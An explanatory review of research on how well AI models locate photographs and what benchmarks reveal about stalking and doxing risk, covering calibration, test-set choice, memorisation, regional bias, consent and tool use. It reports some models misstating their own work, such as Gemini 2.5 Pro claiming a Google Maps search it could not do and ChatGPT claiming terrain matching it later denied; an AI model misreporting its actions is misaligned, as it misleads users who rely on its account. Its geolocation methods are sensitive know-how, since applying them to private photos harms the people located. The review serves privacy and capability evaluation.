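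There is little evidence on how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. GeoGuessBench's *AI Geolocation Benchmark*, a small test on a website with no named author, reports models' stated confidence, from 0 to 100, alongside their results. Gemini 3 Pro and o3 had similar average errors, 134 and 143 km, but their average confidence was 98 and 69. The site also gives each model's expected calibration error. To calculate this, testers group the answers by stated confidence, compare each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were correct, and average the gaps. The result was 0.012 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.315 for o3, so Gemini's stated confidence looks far more accurate.

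Gemini 3 Pro's low calibration error does not mean a user can trust it to find a street. The model is about 98 per cent confident in nearly every answer, so for the error to be this low, roughly 97 per cent or more of its answers must have counted as correct. Its average score is too low for that many to have been within a kilometre, so the site must count much looser guesses as correct. Because the model's confidence barely varies, it also gives users no way to pick out the best guesses. A more useful test would take the 10 per cent of answers in which a model is most confident and count how many fall within a kilometre.

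Users may also judge an answer by the reasons given for it. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) compared models' reasons with 800 explanations that three expert GeoGuessr players wrote for 500 Street View scenes. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes how one of the players, 2025 world champion Radu Casapu, located a rural road. A white house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal, and trees resembling a eucalyptus forest narrowed the location to northern Portugal or Galicia. He chose Galicia because the signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal.

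To score a model's explanation, Talreja and colleagues had a language model compare each of its points with the whole of an expert's explanation and rate the match out of 100. The average rating is the precision, which measures how much of the model's reasoning is supported by the expert's explanation. Comparing each of the expert's points with the whole of the model's explanation gives the recall, which measures how many of the expert's clues the model found. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high. On 225 pairs of explanations that people had also graded, the automatic scores differed from the human ones by about 12 points on average, with a correlation of 0.69. The automatic scores are therefore good enough to compare averages over hundreds of scenes but not to judge a single explanation.

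The experts scored about 57 against one another, since even good players choose different clues. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 43.7. A language model that knew the city and country but never saw the picture scored 18, and some small open models did only slightly better, at 22 to 24. Better reasons did not always mean better guesses. GPT-4.1 named the right country for 78 per cent of the scenes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, with almost the same score for its reasons, did so for 91 per cent. An obvious weakness of the scoring, which Talreja and colleagues acknowledge in part, is that a model could reach the right place by true clues that the expert never mentioned and lose points for them.

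Some of the errors would mislead a user badly. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a roadside post as proof that the scene was in Germany, when it was in Czechia. In another, it claimed to have confirmed the exact spot by searching Google Maps, although it had no tools. Someone who believed that claim might turn up at the wrong address.

Talreja and colleagues note that better explanations could help people who take photographs hide the details that reveal the location. But Jay and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect what it used. A woman who asks a model how it located her picture, and crops out the shop sign mentioned in its answer, may leave in the skyline it relied on.

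## Choosing test photographs the model has not seen

The choice of test photographs can change how great a privacy risk a model appears to pose. *From Pixels to Places* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on three sets of photographs, using the same prompt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median error of 150 km on Google Maps users' photographs of American restaurants, hotels, parks and similar places, 4.2 km on street scenes from around the world, and 0.7 km on the researchers' own unpublished photographs.

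Much of the difference comes from what the pictures show. Gemini labelled 18 per cent of the Google Maps pictures as indoor, compared with under 2 per cent of the researchers' own. Li and colleagues found that most models did better on outdoor, urban and street-level scenes and on pictures with landmarks. A tester therefore has to check how closely the photographs resemble those a stalker would have before using a score to judge privacy risk.

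### Where test photographs come from

Many tests use Google Street View, because its images are plentiful and come with coordinates. Jay and colleagues chose cities of different sizes on every continent, requested an image from a random point within 10 km of each, and pointed the camera in a random direction. This samples whatever Google's cameras passed, including blank walls and empty roads. A stalker is more likely to have a personal photograph, such as a selfie on a balcony, than a street image. *LocationAgent* (2026) points out that the two kinds of image differ in perspective, composition and quality.

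Street-level sets also differ greatly. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a median error of 10.5 km on Li and colleagues' street scenes, which came from 396 cities and excluded poor-quality images and those with glare or reflections. Grainge and colleagues gave the same model 500 images from a street-level collection that covers more than 70,000 cities as well as rural areas. It came within 100 km on only 11.6 per cent of them. The gap is so large that differences in set-up probably contributed too.

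People took Flickr photographs for their own reasons, so the pictures are closer to what a stalker might find. The usual source is YFCC100M, a very large collection of openly licensed Flickr images. *Where in the World is this Image?* (2022) describes random samples from it that contain food and portraits as well as landmarks. But the photographers chose to share these pictures with the location attached, and many took them at the same famous viewpoints. A stalker's photographs are also probably recent, while the collection is at least ten years old, and the bakery in Recife may have changed its name since then.

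Landmark collections are the least like the photographs a stalker would use. If a model recognises the Eiffel Tower behind someone, it reveals only that the person went to Paris, which any of their friends could have worked out from the picture. *Where on Earth?* (2025) lists Google's landmark datasets among those that researchers have used to train geolocation systems at global scale.

GPTGeoChat, one of the four sets that Grainge and colleagues used, has 1,000 images meant to resemble those on social media, about half of them from the United States. GPT-4.1 placed 61 per cent within 1 km of their true location, but roughly 85 per cent of the images contain text. If a stalker's pictures contain less text, this score will overstate the chances of locating them.

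Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, used photographs that were closer to the real threat. They took 500 high-resolution iPhone photographs in six areas of California, and staged more than 100 scenes to look like pictures people post. They sorted most of the set, called DoxBench, into three levels of risk. Level 1 shows an identifiable person away from home, level 2 shows a home or the space right next to it but no identifiable person, and level 3 shows both. A separate class contains reflections, such as those in car bodies and glass.

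Luo and colleagues argue that earlier tests underestimated what models can infer because they relied on public landmarks and low-resolution street images. But in their own results, the share of guesses within about 560 metres fell by 11 percentage points from level 1 to level 2, and by another 3 points at level 3. Low resolution may well make models look weaker than they are, but a test built on public places could still overstate how easily models find homes.

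Unpublished private photographs are in principle the best match for what a stalker may have, such as pictures from a private account or an old conversation, but the researchers usually take the test photographs themselves. Gemini classed only 8 of Li and colleagues' private photographs as rural and 4 as indoor. Li and colleagues describe 220 photographs, although their breakdown by scene adds up to 270. A low median error on such a set is good evidence of how well a model locates photographs of the places where the researchers live and travel, but much weaker evidence of how well it locates photographs of a farmhouse or a bedroom.

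All of these tests score one photograph at a time, but a stalker may have access to someone's whole account and can use whichever picture reveals the most. Jay and colleagues suggest that future work test an agent that searches dummy social media accounts for the most useful images. This would be more realistic than testing a larger sample of single pictures.

### Removing the hard photographs

Testers often discard photographs that nobody could locate. The makers of the IM2GPS test hand-picked locatable images, while the YFCC4k set is a random sample of Flickr. *Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization* (2026) lists results for PIGEON on YFCC4k and on Im2GPS3k, a larger successor to IM2GPS that it describes as curated. PIGEON placed 36.7 per cent of the curated images within 25 km but only 23.7 per cent of the random ones. The choice of set made much less difference within 1 km, where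 the shares were 11.3 and 10.4 per cent.

In *GEO-Detective*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) rated 1,000 Flickr images by visible clues, giving the most points for landmarks and then for text, and sorted them into five levels of difficulty. OpenAI's o3 named the right city for 58 per cent of the easy images, 9.7 per cent of the difficult ones and about 28 per cent of all 1,000. Dropping the 450 images rated difficult or worse would raise the overall score to 44 per cent, but it would also discard about 42 images that o3 had located correctly.

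A narrower filter is easier to defend. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) used YFCC100M and removed images that are impossible to locate, such as vector art and extreme close-ups. Excluding drawings is reasonable because a model's ability to locate them does not affect anyone's safety. But the share of images removed affects how to interpret the score, and Anthropic did not report it.

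Whether to filter depends on which risk the tester wants to measure. The unfiltered score estimates the risk from posting one ordinary picture, while the filtered score is closer to the risk from a stalker who has a hundred pictures and can ignore those with no location clues, such as pictures of food. Testers could easily report both.

### Balance between regions

Public photographs come disproportionately from rich countries. In Li and colleagues' street scenes, Europe supplies 52 per cent of the images and Africa 2.4 per cent. Failing on every African image would therefore lower a model's overall accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. Jay and colleagues report thin coverage of Russia, China, Africa and rural areas.

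Testers can correct for this by sampling each continent separately, as Anthropic did with its Flickr images, but this does not account for differences within a continent. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025), which introduces a test for South Korea, criticises most tests for comparing only countries or continents and rarely examining models' tendency to favour developed or well-known places.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters*, looked for this tendency. They collected 1,200 Street View images from 111 cities in 43 countries, with ten or more per city, and asked four models three times per image for the continent, country, city and street. Half of the test covers ten large cities in each of six countries: Australia, Brazil, India, Nigeria, Russia and the United States. The other half covers 60 of the world's most populous cities, with at most two from any country.

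The choice of cities alone made a large difference. GPT-4o named the right city in 40 per cent of its answers in the first half and 67 per cent in the second, a gap that Huang and colleagues attributed to the better-known cities in the second half.

Within the second half, they compared groups of cities. They called a city developed if it was among the 50 with the most millionaires, and populous if it had more than 10 million people. The figures below are averages over the four models.

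| Comparison | Right city, higher group | Right city, lower group |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 48.8% (developed) | 41.7% (developing) |
| Population | 52.4% (over 10 million) | 38.5% (smaller) |
| UN regional group | 56.5% (Western Europe and others) | 37.4% (Africa) |

The average gaps are therefore about 7 points for wealth and 14 for population. The abstract gives 12.5 and 17, which are the largest falls for any single model. The wealth gap was 8.5 points for GPT-4o but less than one point for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even the "smaller" cities in this half are among the most populous in the world, so the comparison can't show how models do on a town of 20,000 people.

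Part of the gap comes from models guessing the largest city too often. GPT-4o answered "Lagos" 131 times in 300 answers about Nigerian images, but only 30 of the 300 concerned images from Lagos, so at least 101 of the 131 were wrong. "São Paulo" made up 60 per cent of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers about Brazilian images. Such guessing raises accuracy on images from the largest city and lowers it on images from elsewhere. It would reduce accuracy less in real use, because far more photographs presumably come from Lagos than from Nnewi, a smaller Nigerian city that GPT-4o never named.

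Huang and colleagues treat lower accuracy in Africa as a bias that developers should reduce. That is clearly right for a disaster-relief tool but less clear for privacy, because a model without the bias would make people in Nnewi as easy to find as people in New York. Testers should report accuracy by region either way.

### Did the model remember the photograph?

Memorisation is a serious alternative explanation for high scores on old public test sets, because the model may have seen the photographs in training and be recalling their locations instead of inferring them. If a model has learned that a particular Flickr image was taken at a particular spot in Lisbon, it will locate that image correctly in a test, but this won't help it locate a new picture uploaded by a stalker.

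The risk is easiest to see with specialised systems, whose training data researchers can inspect. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) measured how far each test location lay from the nearest training location. The median distance was 81 metres for Im2GPS3k, and across the Flickr tests 87 to 97 per cent of locations were within a kilometre of a training location. A system could get many of these right by finding a similar training image and copying its coordinates. Outsiders have to use indirect checks for models like GPT-4o, whose training data is secret.

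**Photographs taken after the training cut-off.** A model cannot have memorised a picture that did not exist when its training data ended. Anthropic repeated its test with such images and reported a similar distribution of results, but gave no figures. Huang and colleagues compared Street View images from 2014, 2019 and 2024 at the same 30 locations in Denver, Las Vegas and New York. City-level accuracy was 79.2 per cent for the 2014 images, 84.6 per cent for 2019 and 82.5 per cent for 2024. The gap between 2019 and 2024 is smaller than the difference a single location could make, and accuracy was lowest on the oldest images, which had been available longest. Memorising individual images therefore probably explains little of the score in these three cities. But this check cannot rule out that the model had seen the same streets in earlier pictures.

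Jay and colleagues make a similar argument without a new set of images. They write that Street View contains billions of views, so the chance that a model has already seen a particular one is near zero. Even if that is true of the exact frame, a model may have trained on another frame taken ten metres down the road.

**Photographs never published** rule out memorisation of the test picture, provided that nobody has uploaded them anywhere. Huang and colleagues compared ten of their own photographs from each of six cities with Street View images. GPT-4o did better on the private photographs in four cities, including Shanghai, where it scored 93 per cent on them and 37 per cent on Street View. It did somewhat worse on them in Mexico City and Sydney. Huang and colleagues suggest that the private pictures had a wider view and more context. This is strong evidence that GPT-4o can locate new pictures,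 but it does not show how much memorisation helped on the Street View images, because the two sets differ in difficulty.

The check also works only for a limited time. Zhang and colleagues admit that their Flickr images may have been in the models' training data, so they add DoxBench as a cleaner test because it dates from April 2025. That was reasonable for the models they used, but DoxBench has since been online, so a model trained in 2026 may have it in its training data.

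Huang et al. and Grainge et al. removed each file's metadata, including any stored coordinates, so that a model could not read the location from the file. When Zhang et al. altered the metadata, o3's city-level accuracy stayed at 27 per cent, so o3 was evidently not relying on it. Stripping metadata is essential, but it does not address memorisation, because a model can locate a picture it has memorised without the file's coordinates. A descriptive file name could also reveal the location.

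A tester can check for memorisation by giving the model only a photograph's label, such as its Flickr number, and asking for the location. A correct answer would strongly suggest memorisation. Anthropic ran this kind of probe on users in an old set of tweets and found no sign of recall, but did not report one for its photographs. A negative result would be weaker evidence with photographs than with tweets, because a model could recognise a picture even if it couldn't connect the number with a place.

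Captions may also leak answers. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared models trained on images and text with models trained on images alone. The models trained with text did better, possibly because some captions named the place, so the researchers removed YFCC100M images whose captions mentioned countries or coordinates and tested again. They concluded that exact memorisation of captions did not explain the difference. The filter could have missed captions that named a city or a bar but no country.

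All these checks concern whether a model remembers a test item. They do not exclude knowledge of the place, and a privacy test should not try to exclude it. Suppose a model has seen dozens of other people's pictures of the street outside the flat in Recife, and recognises the bakery in a new photograph taken from the window. It could use the same knowledge just as well to locate the stalker's picture, and that ability puts the woman in the flat at risk.

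To measure how far this knowledge extends, testers could take new photographs on heavily photographed streets and on streets with few public images, then compare the share of close guesses. If accuracy were much lower on the second group, the risk would fall mainly on people who live in heavily photographed places. If accuracy were similar on both, the model would be relying on more general clues, and far more people would be exposed.

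### Consent, homes and publication

The most realistic test photographs are also the most intrusive. A picture of an identifiable person at home, labelled with its true coordinates, contains the information a stalker would want. Researchers have found several ways to avoid this problem, but most make the test less realistic.

Li and colleagues removed Google Maps pictures with identifiable faces, and Google blurs faces and number plates in Street View. This protects bystanders, but models may be more willing to answer when no person is visible. Luo and colleagues also found that models often used number-plate patterns as clues, which blurring can hide.

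Using openly licensed Flickr images avoids some copyright problems, but the photographer's licence does not mean that the people in the picture have consented. Someone who shared a holiday album before 2016 also did not agree to its use in testing whether AI can find her.

Luo and colleagues posed for the staged scenes themselves and report that no identifiable third parties appear. Under their institutions' policies, the work did not count as human-subjects research. They also took pictures in residential neighbourhoods, from a car and on foot, so some of the homes presumably belong to people who never agreed to take part. A house front is visible to anyone who walks past, and an address without a name reveals little, but the risk grows if someone can connect the picture to the person who lives there.

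Luo and colleagues posted DoxBench on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, so other researchers can check their results and test new models on the same pictures. But developers can also train on those pictures, deliberately or not. Huang and colleagues released only coordinates, partly to comply with Google's terms, and expect others to download the images from Google. A later team might receive newer images of the same streets and get different scores only because the images changed.

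It is probably better to keep photographs of real homes private and have an independent body run the tests. Volunteers could contribute pictures of their own homes, with a right to withdraw them. The testers could publish the filtering rules, the number of images per region and type, and a few staged examples. Outsiders would have to trust the independent body. Volunteers would too, because testing a commercial model usually means sending their photographs to the company that runs it.

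## How precisely models locate photographs

In a test that Anthropic published in September 2026, the two best models placed almost a quarter of ordinary Flickr photographs within a kilometre of where they were taken, without a search engine or any other tool. OpenAI's statement that GPT-4V generally could not locate photographs more precisely than the city would still be literally true of these models, because they missed by more than a kilometre on the rest. But a stalker with several photographs may need to locate only one, and can also use a search engine and a map.

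Results from before 2025, such as PIGEON's and OpenAI's own, are now useful mainly for comparison. Later tests cover GPT-4-class models and their successors.

### GPT-4-class models on their own

The test that Jay and colleagues published in February 2025 is among the least flattering to the models. They showed 16 models random Street View images, told each to act as a competitive GeoGuessr player, and asked it to describe the clues before guessing. OpenAI's o1 had the lowest median error, at 183 km, followed by GPT-4o at 216 km and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash at 287 and 299 km. The abstract says that "many" models had medians under 300 km, but only these four did. The open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ranged from 475 km for Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B to 3,512 km for a version of LLaVA. (Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku have identical results apart from one kilometre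 in the mean, so one of the two rows is probably a copying mistake.)

GPT-4o named the right country for 83 per cent of the images and the right city for 12 per cent, so "no finer than the city" overstated the model's precision on these images. More than a third of the cities had fewer than 200,000 inhabitants, and the camera pointed in a random direction, so many images probably showed little besides a road and some walls.

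In August 2025 Grainge and colleagues published results for 25 models. These results look very different, mainly because of the photographs. The table gives six of the models.

| Model | Social-media-like images, within 1 km | Flickr images (Im2GPS3k), within 1 km | Street-level images, within 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 16.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61% | 19.1% | 11.6% |
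| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% | 12.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 14.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 36% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

The abstract gives GPT-4.1's score of 61 per cent without saying how close a guess had to be. That score counts guesses within 1 km of the true location, whereas the street-level scores count guesses within 100 km, so the gap between the two kinds of image is even wider than the percentages suggest.

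The results for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are important for assessing OpenAI's claim because both models belong to the same generation as GPT-4V. Both placed well over half of the social-media-like images within a kilometre. Most of the images in this set contain text. OpenAI may have been right about the pictures it used in 2023, but its claim was probably wrong for photographs with a readable shop sign.

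These scores are less certain than they look. The set has 1,000 images, but all 25 models scored a whole number of per cent, which is very unlikely unless the test used only 100 of them. With 100 images, the 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-4.1 runs from about 51 to 70 per cent. Its lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Grainge and colleagues call significant, would be a single image. The street-level scores may also be too low. Half of GPT-4o's guesses in Jay and colleagues' test fell within 216 km of the true location, so it would be odd if only 6 per cent fell within 100 km on broadly similar images.

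How precisely a model can locate a photograph depends heavily on what the photograph shows. Popular Science's *What to remove from photos before posting online* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all identified a view of the Strand in London, but could name only the country for an almost empty road in Russia.

The set-up can matter just as much. When Grainge and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 27B, it named the right city in only 2.3 per cent of cases, and they report that Gemma models consistently failed to give direct answers. The security company McAfee gave the same model 21,236 travel photographs and asked for the city and country. Gemma succeeded 87 per cent of the time and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 30B 91 per cent, according to Clubic's *90% du temps, une photo de vacances suffit à trahir votre position*. McAfee has a commercial interest in alarming results, and its photographs came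 mostly from public collections, which probably include many famous sights. Still, both models are free and ran on McAfee's own machines.

The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open source AI geolocation to near parity* reports that GeoVista, another open model, named the right city for 72.7 per cent of the images in its developers' own test, compared with 79.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 67.1 per cent for GPT-5. Identifying the city no longer seems to require a leading company's model, at least when the photograph has good clues. These scores don't measure how often the models found the right street.

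### Anthropic's 6,000 photographs

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, published a test of how precisely models locate photographs. The team gave 6,000 Flickr photographs to four Claude models and to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The models had no metadata and no tools, such as reverse image search.

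| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 both had a median error of about 385 km. But Kimi placed 16.7 per cent of the photographs within a kilometre, compared with 9.9 per cent for Sonnet, a difference of about 400 photographs. The medians don't reflect this difference because they don't measure how close the better half of each model's guesses were.

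The median error also exaggerates the gap between Kimi K3 and Opus 5. Opus's median error is less than half of Kimi's, but the shares of photographs they place within a kilometre of the true location differ by only 1.3 percentage points.

Anthropic attributes the jump from Opus 5 to the Mythos models to better vision and more knowledge of the world. Mythos 5 correctly located a photograph of the Stags Head, a pub in Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 fixed on a more famous pub of the same name in New Zealand. Sonnet answered Wellington, and Opus, after some confusion, answered Melbourne. An unaided model can use the name on a sign only if it has learned about the right pub, whereas anyone with a search engine could list all the pubs of that name and compare their fronts.

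GPT-4 Turbo had already placed 16 per cent of the Im2GPS3k photographs within a kilometre of where they were taken, nearly the same share as Kimi K3 managed here. This suggests that GPT-4-class models could already locate a substantial minority of Flickr photographs to within a few streets. The similar shares don't show that the two models are equally good, because Im2GPS3k is a curated set that has been public for years.

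### What prompts, clues and extra guesses add

All these scores come from testers who asked once and supplied only the picture. Luo and colleagues tried harder, using the 500 iPhone photographs from California in DoxBench. They counted a guess as close if it fell within 564 metres (1,850 feet), because California's privacy law treats location data that precise as sensitive. A circle of that radius covers about one square kilometre. For comparison, they also recruited 268 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to locate photographs. These people could search the internet but had less than six months' experience of geolocation.

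| | Gave an address (one guess) | Within 564 m, one guess | Within 564 m, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 19.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 17.4% | 22.0% |
| o3 | 81% | 14.7% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 13.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Non-expert people | 99% | 6.0% | – |

Asking for three guesses helped every model in the table. Part of the gain for o3 and GPT-4.1 came from answering more often, but GPT-5 answered slightly less often and still gained almost five points. A stalker who gets three addresses can look at them all in Street View within a few minutes.

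GPT-4o scored low mostly because it usually declined to answer. It gave an address for only 13 per cent of the photographs, but about half of those addresses were within 564 metres. When Luo and colleagues prompted it to work through the visual clues before answering, it gave an address for 74 per cent of the photographs it had previously left unanswered, and was close on 11.6 per cent of them. Those photographs made up 87 per cent of the set, so the prompt added about 10 points. Assuming GPT-4o did no worse on the rest, this raised its overall share of close answers from 6 to roughly 16 per cent, level with o3.

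Working through the clues also made answers more accurate, though the effect was smaller. On photographs the models had already answered, the same prompt raised GPT-4.1's share of close guesses from 17.4 to 20.6 per cent and Claude Opus 4's from 24.5 to 30.9 per cent. The average gain across four models was 4.9 percentage points.

Built-in reasoning, where a model works through a problem at length without being told to, seems to add less than one might expect. GPT-4.1 doesn't do this and came within a point of o3, which does. In Jay and colleagues' Street View test, o1, which also reasons, had a median error only 33 km lower than GPT-4o's. Other differences between the models could explain these gaps. Luo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running Claude Sonnet 4 with its reasoning mode off and on. With reasoning on, the share of photographs for which it gave an address fell from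 23 to 9 per cent, and its share of close guesses fell from 4.9 to 3.3 per cent. Reasoning may well have improved the answers the model did give, but it also made the model answer much less often.

Luo and colleagues also built GeoMiner, in which one model lists the clues in a photograph and another uses them to guess the location. In tests with GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, it raised the share of close guesses, compared with the step-by-step prompt, by an average of 6.4 percentage points on photographs that the model had originally answered, but by only 0.4 points on the others. GPT-4o had originally answered so few photographs that gains of this size would raise its share of close guesses over the whole set by little more than one point.

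GeoMiner's clues all come from the photograph. Luo and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing else about the target, and they say outside information would make the risk worse. A former partner, for example, might know that a woman in a photograph works at a hospital in Recife and walks there from her flat. That would probably help more than a second model's description of the palm trees, but Luo and colleagues didn't test it.

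ETHAN, a 2025 system that leads a model through the clues in stages, placed 28.7 per cent of its test photographs within 1 km. That figure is hard to compare with the others because scores depend on both how the model is prompted and how hard the photographs are to locate.

Luo and colleagues' photographs were probably easy to place in the right part of California. o3's mean error on those it answered was 13.6 km, so it can hardly ever have confused San Francisco with Los Angeles, more than 500 km away. But o3 named the right city for only about 28 per cent of the Flickr images in GEO-Detective (November 2025), so the results from California may not carry over to places that models recognise less easily.

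### Zooming in and searching

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Luo and colleagues note that it can zoom in on parts of an image, search the internet and use other tools. In the Recife example, it could enlarge the bakery's awning to read the telephone number, then look it up. According to *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a post on the map blog The Map Room, press reports that month described ChatGPT's ability to pinpoint where photographs were taken as "scary".

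In a remark that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog that April, Eliot Higgins, the founder of Bellingcat, said that models had "improved dramatically" since Bellingcat tested them in 2023. Higgins compared the change to switching from a hand whisk to an electric one, which does the same job faster but still leaves the cook to check the result.

The press reports and Higgins's remark don't show how much of the improvement came from the tools. Measuring that requires giving the same model the same photographs with and without the tools. Jay and colleagues did this with Google Lens, which finds pictures similar to one the user supplies. GPT-4o made a guess, received the top ten results and guessed again. Its median error rose from 197 to 368 km. The share of guesses with the right country fell from 80 to 4 per cent, and the share with the right city fell from 12 per cent to zero.

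Jay and colleagues suggest that irrelevant search results misled the model. That may explain part of the decline, but half of the model's second guesses were still within 368 km of the true location. A model that close could hardly name the wrong country 96 per cent of the time. It seems more likely that the program recorded place names incorrectly, so the experiment is weak evidence that search makes models worse at locating photographs.

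Jay and colleagues got much better results by letting the model turn the Street View camera and request more images from the same spot. GPT-4o's median error fell from 226 km with one view to 127 km with four, then rose slightly to 140 km with five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 394 to 255 km over five views, while the smaller GPT-4o mini barely improved. The benefit comes from the extra pictures, so it is more relevant to someone who has several photographs of the same street than to a stalker who has only one.

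In its 2025 tests, Bellingcat compared finished products, some with built-in search. In June, its investigators gave 20 models 25 of their own holiday photographs and used Google Lens as a control. A few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Lens, and the rest did worse. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, which republished Bellingcat's article on the next round of tests, names OpenAI's o4-mini-high as the June winner. Bellingcat's 2026 article names GPT 4o-mini, a different model, presumably by mistake. The investigators scored answers from 0 to 10, with full marks for a correct neighbourhood, trail or landmark, so these results can't be converted into distances.

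In August 2025 they tested 24 models on 20 of the photographs, leaving out five they had since published. Google's AI Mode came first, and GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high. One photograph showed a hotel on the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Only AI Mode named Noordwijk. Most older models had recognised the Netherlands, but many chose Scheveningen, another seaside town with a Ferris wheel. GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 Thinking placed the beach in France.

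AI Mode is a search product that runs on a version of Gemini 2.5. Access to search can't fully explain its result, because it also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which searches the web too. GPT-5's poor result is hard to reconcile with Luo and colleagues' tests, where it beat o3 and o4-mini. They tested it through the API at a fixed reasoning setting on hundreds of photographs, while Bellingcat used the consumer version on 20. According to GIJN, Bellingcat concluded that progress is not guaranteed. That was fair at the time, but the 2026 results suggest otherwise.

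In November 2026, fact-checkers at the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) tested the free version of ChatGPT, running on GPT-6 with search, on ten photographs from colleagues' phones. Each photograph came from a different country, and the fact-checkers had removed the coordinates. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026) reports a median error of 0.39 km, with six of the ten photographs placed within a kilometre. The fact-checkers ran the test only once and warn that chance may have affected the results. With ten photographs, six successes are compatible with a true rate from about 31 to 83 per cent.

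One photograph showed a stretch of coast in the far south of Chile. ChatGPT detected a pier, searched, and found a 2023 Chilean government decree on maritime concessions. The decree mentioned a pier, a seafront walk, green space and a boathouse at Bahía Porvenir, which matched the picture. Gemini started from the lens-shaped clouds, which form where strong moist winds cross mountains near a coast. Such clouds can narrow the search to a type of region, but not to a particular bay.

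Search didn't help every model that much. DeepSeek also had it switched on, but its median error was 420 km, while Gemini's was 259 km. The fact-checkers warn that a model that starts with the wrong place can then collect evidence for it, and that a chatbot's account of its methods may be wrong. For example, ChatGPT described matching the terrain in Google Earth but later wrote that it had not really done so.

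They also tried Geo-Sleuth, an open-source tool that reads any text in the picture, runs a reverse image search and lists candidate places. It then compares the picture with satellite images and street-level panoramas, and uses shadows, terrain and the skyline to narrow the list. The language model, in this case GPT-5.6 Sol, examines only the few best candidates. The median error was 0.63 km, slightly worse than ChatGPT's. That difference means very little with ten photographs, but the test gave no sign that the elaborate procedure beat an ordinary chatbot with a search engine.

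GeoSeer, a commercial service that the fact-checkers also tested, claims on its website to place 67 per cent of the photographs in Im2GPS3k within a kilometre of where they were taken. GPT-4.1 placed 19.1 per cent of them that closely. GeoSeer had the highest total score on the ten new photographs, but 澎湃新闻 reports that far fewer of its guesses fell within 1 km than within 25 km. This is reason to doubt that the company's figure, which comes from an old public set, would hold for a stranger's new picture.

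### The "superhuman" claim

Anthropic concluded from its Flickr test that leading models are "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". It had no human results for those photographs, so it used figures that Haas and colleagues had reported from 458 GeoGuessr duels. The median error was 151 km for players in the Champion Division (the top 0.01 per cent), 174 km for the Master Division and 1,714 km for the Gold Division. Both Mythos models beat the champions' median, and Opus 5, at 181 km, was about level with the Masters.

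The players could pan and move around in Street View scenes, while the models saw one still picture. Anthropic mentions this difference, which makes the models' results more impressive. Other differences may favour the models. People tend to photograph things that interest them, so a Flickr picture may show a church or a named pub where a random Street View scene has only hedges. GeoGuessr players also face a time limit. It isn't clear whether the comparison favours the models or the players overall.

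A more serious problem is that this standard is old, and a model can easily meet it without finding the right street. In 2023, PIGEON had a median error of about 45 km on the same kind of images that the players saw. That was slightly better than Mythos 5's median on Flickr images, but only about 5 per cent of PIGEON's guesses were within a kilometre. Jay and colleagues also claimed to have surpassed the champions, because GPT-4o had a median error of 150.8 km after three views of each scene. This was about 200 metres lower than the champions' median, which came from a different set of images.

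Anthropic does not report what share of human guesses falls within a kilometre. GeoGuessr duels would be a poor source for that figure, because the game's scoring gives players little reason to spend time refining a guess by a few streets.

Tests that give people and models the same pictures are more informative. Georgia Tech (2026) reports that its team of three expert players scored 96 per cent on the Street View scenes in GeoRC, and the best model 90 per cent. These appear to be scores for naming the country, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had a country score of 91 per cent in the underlying study. Talreja and colleagues write in the abstract that large commercial models rival human experts at predicting locations, a more modest claim than Anthropic's. On DoxBench, by contrast, the best models placed about three times as many photographs within 564 metres as the non-experts did. The non-experts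 were paid by the task and may not have tried very hard, but the gap is large.

Models are probably better than untrained people at guessing close to the true location, and roughly comparable to expert players at recognising a country. None of these comparisons includes a professional investigator with satellite images, a search engine and several hours to work. Bellingcat does this kind of investigation, and it ran its third round of tests in October 2026 in response to Anthropic's claim.

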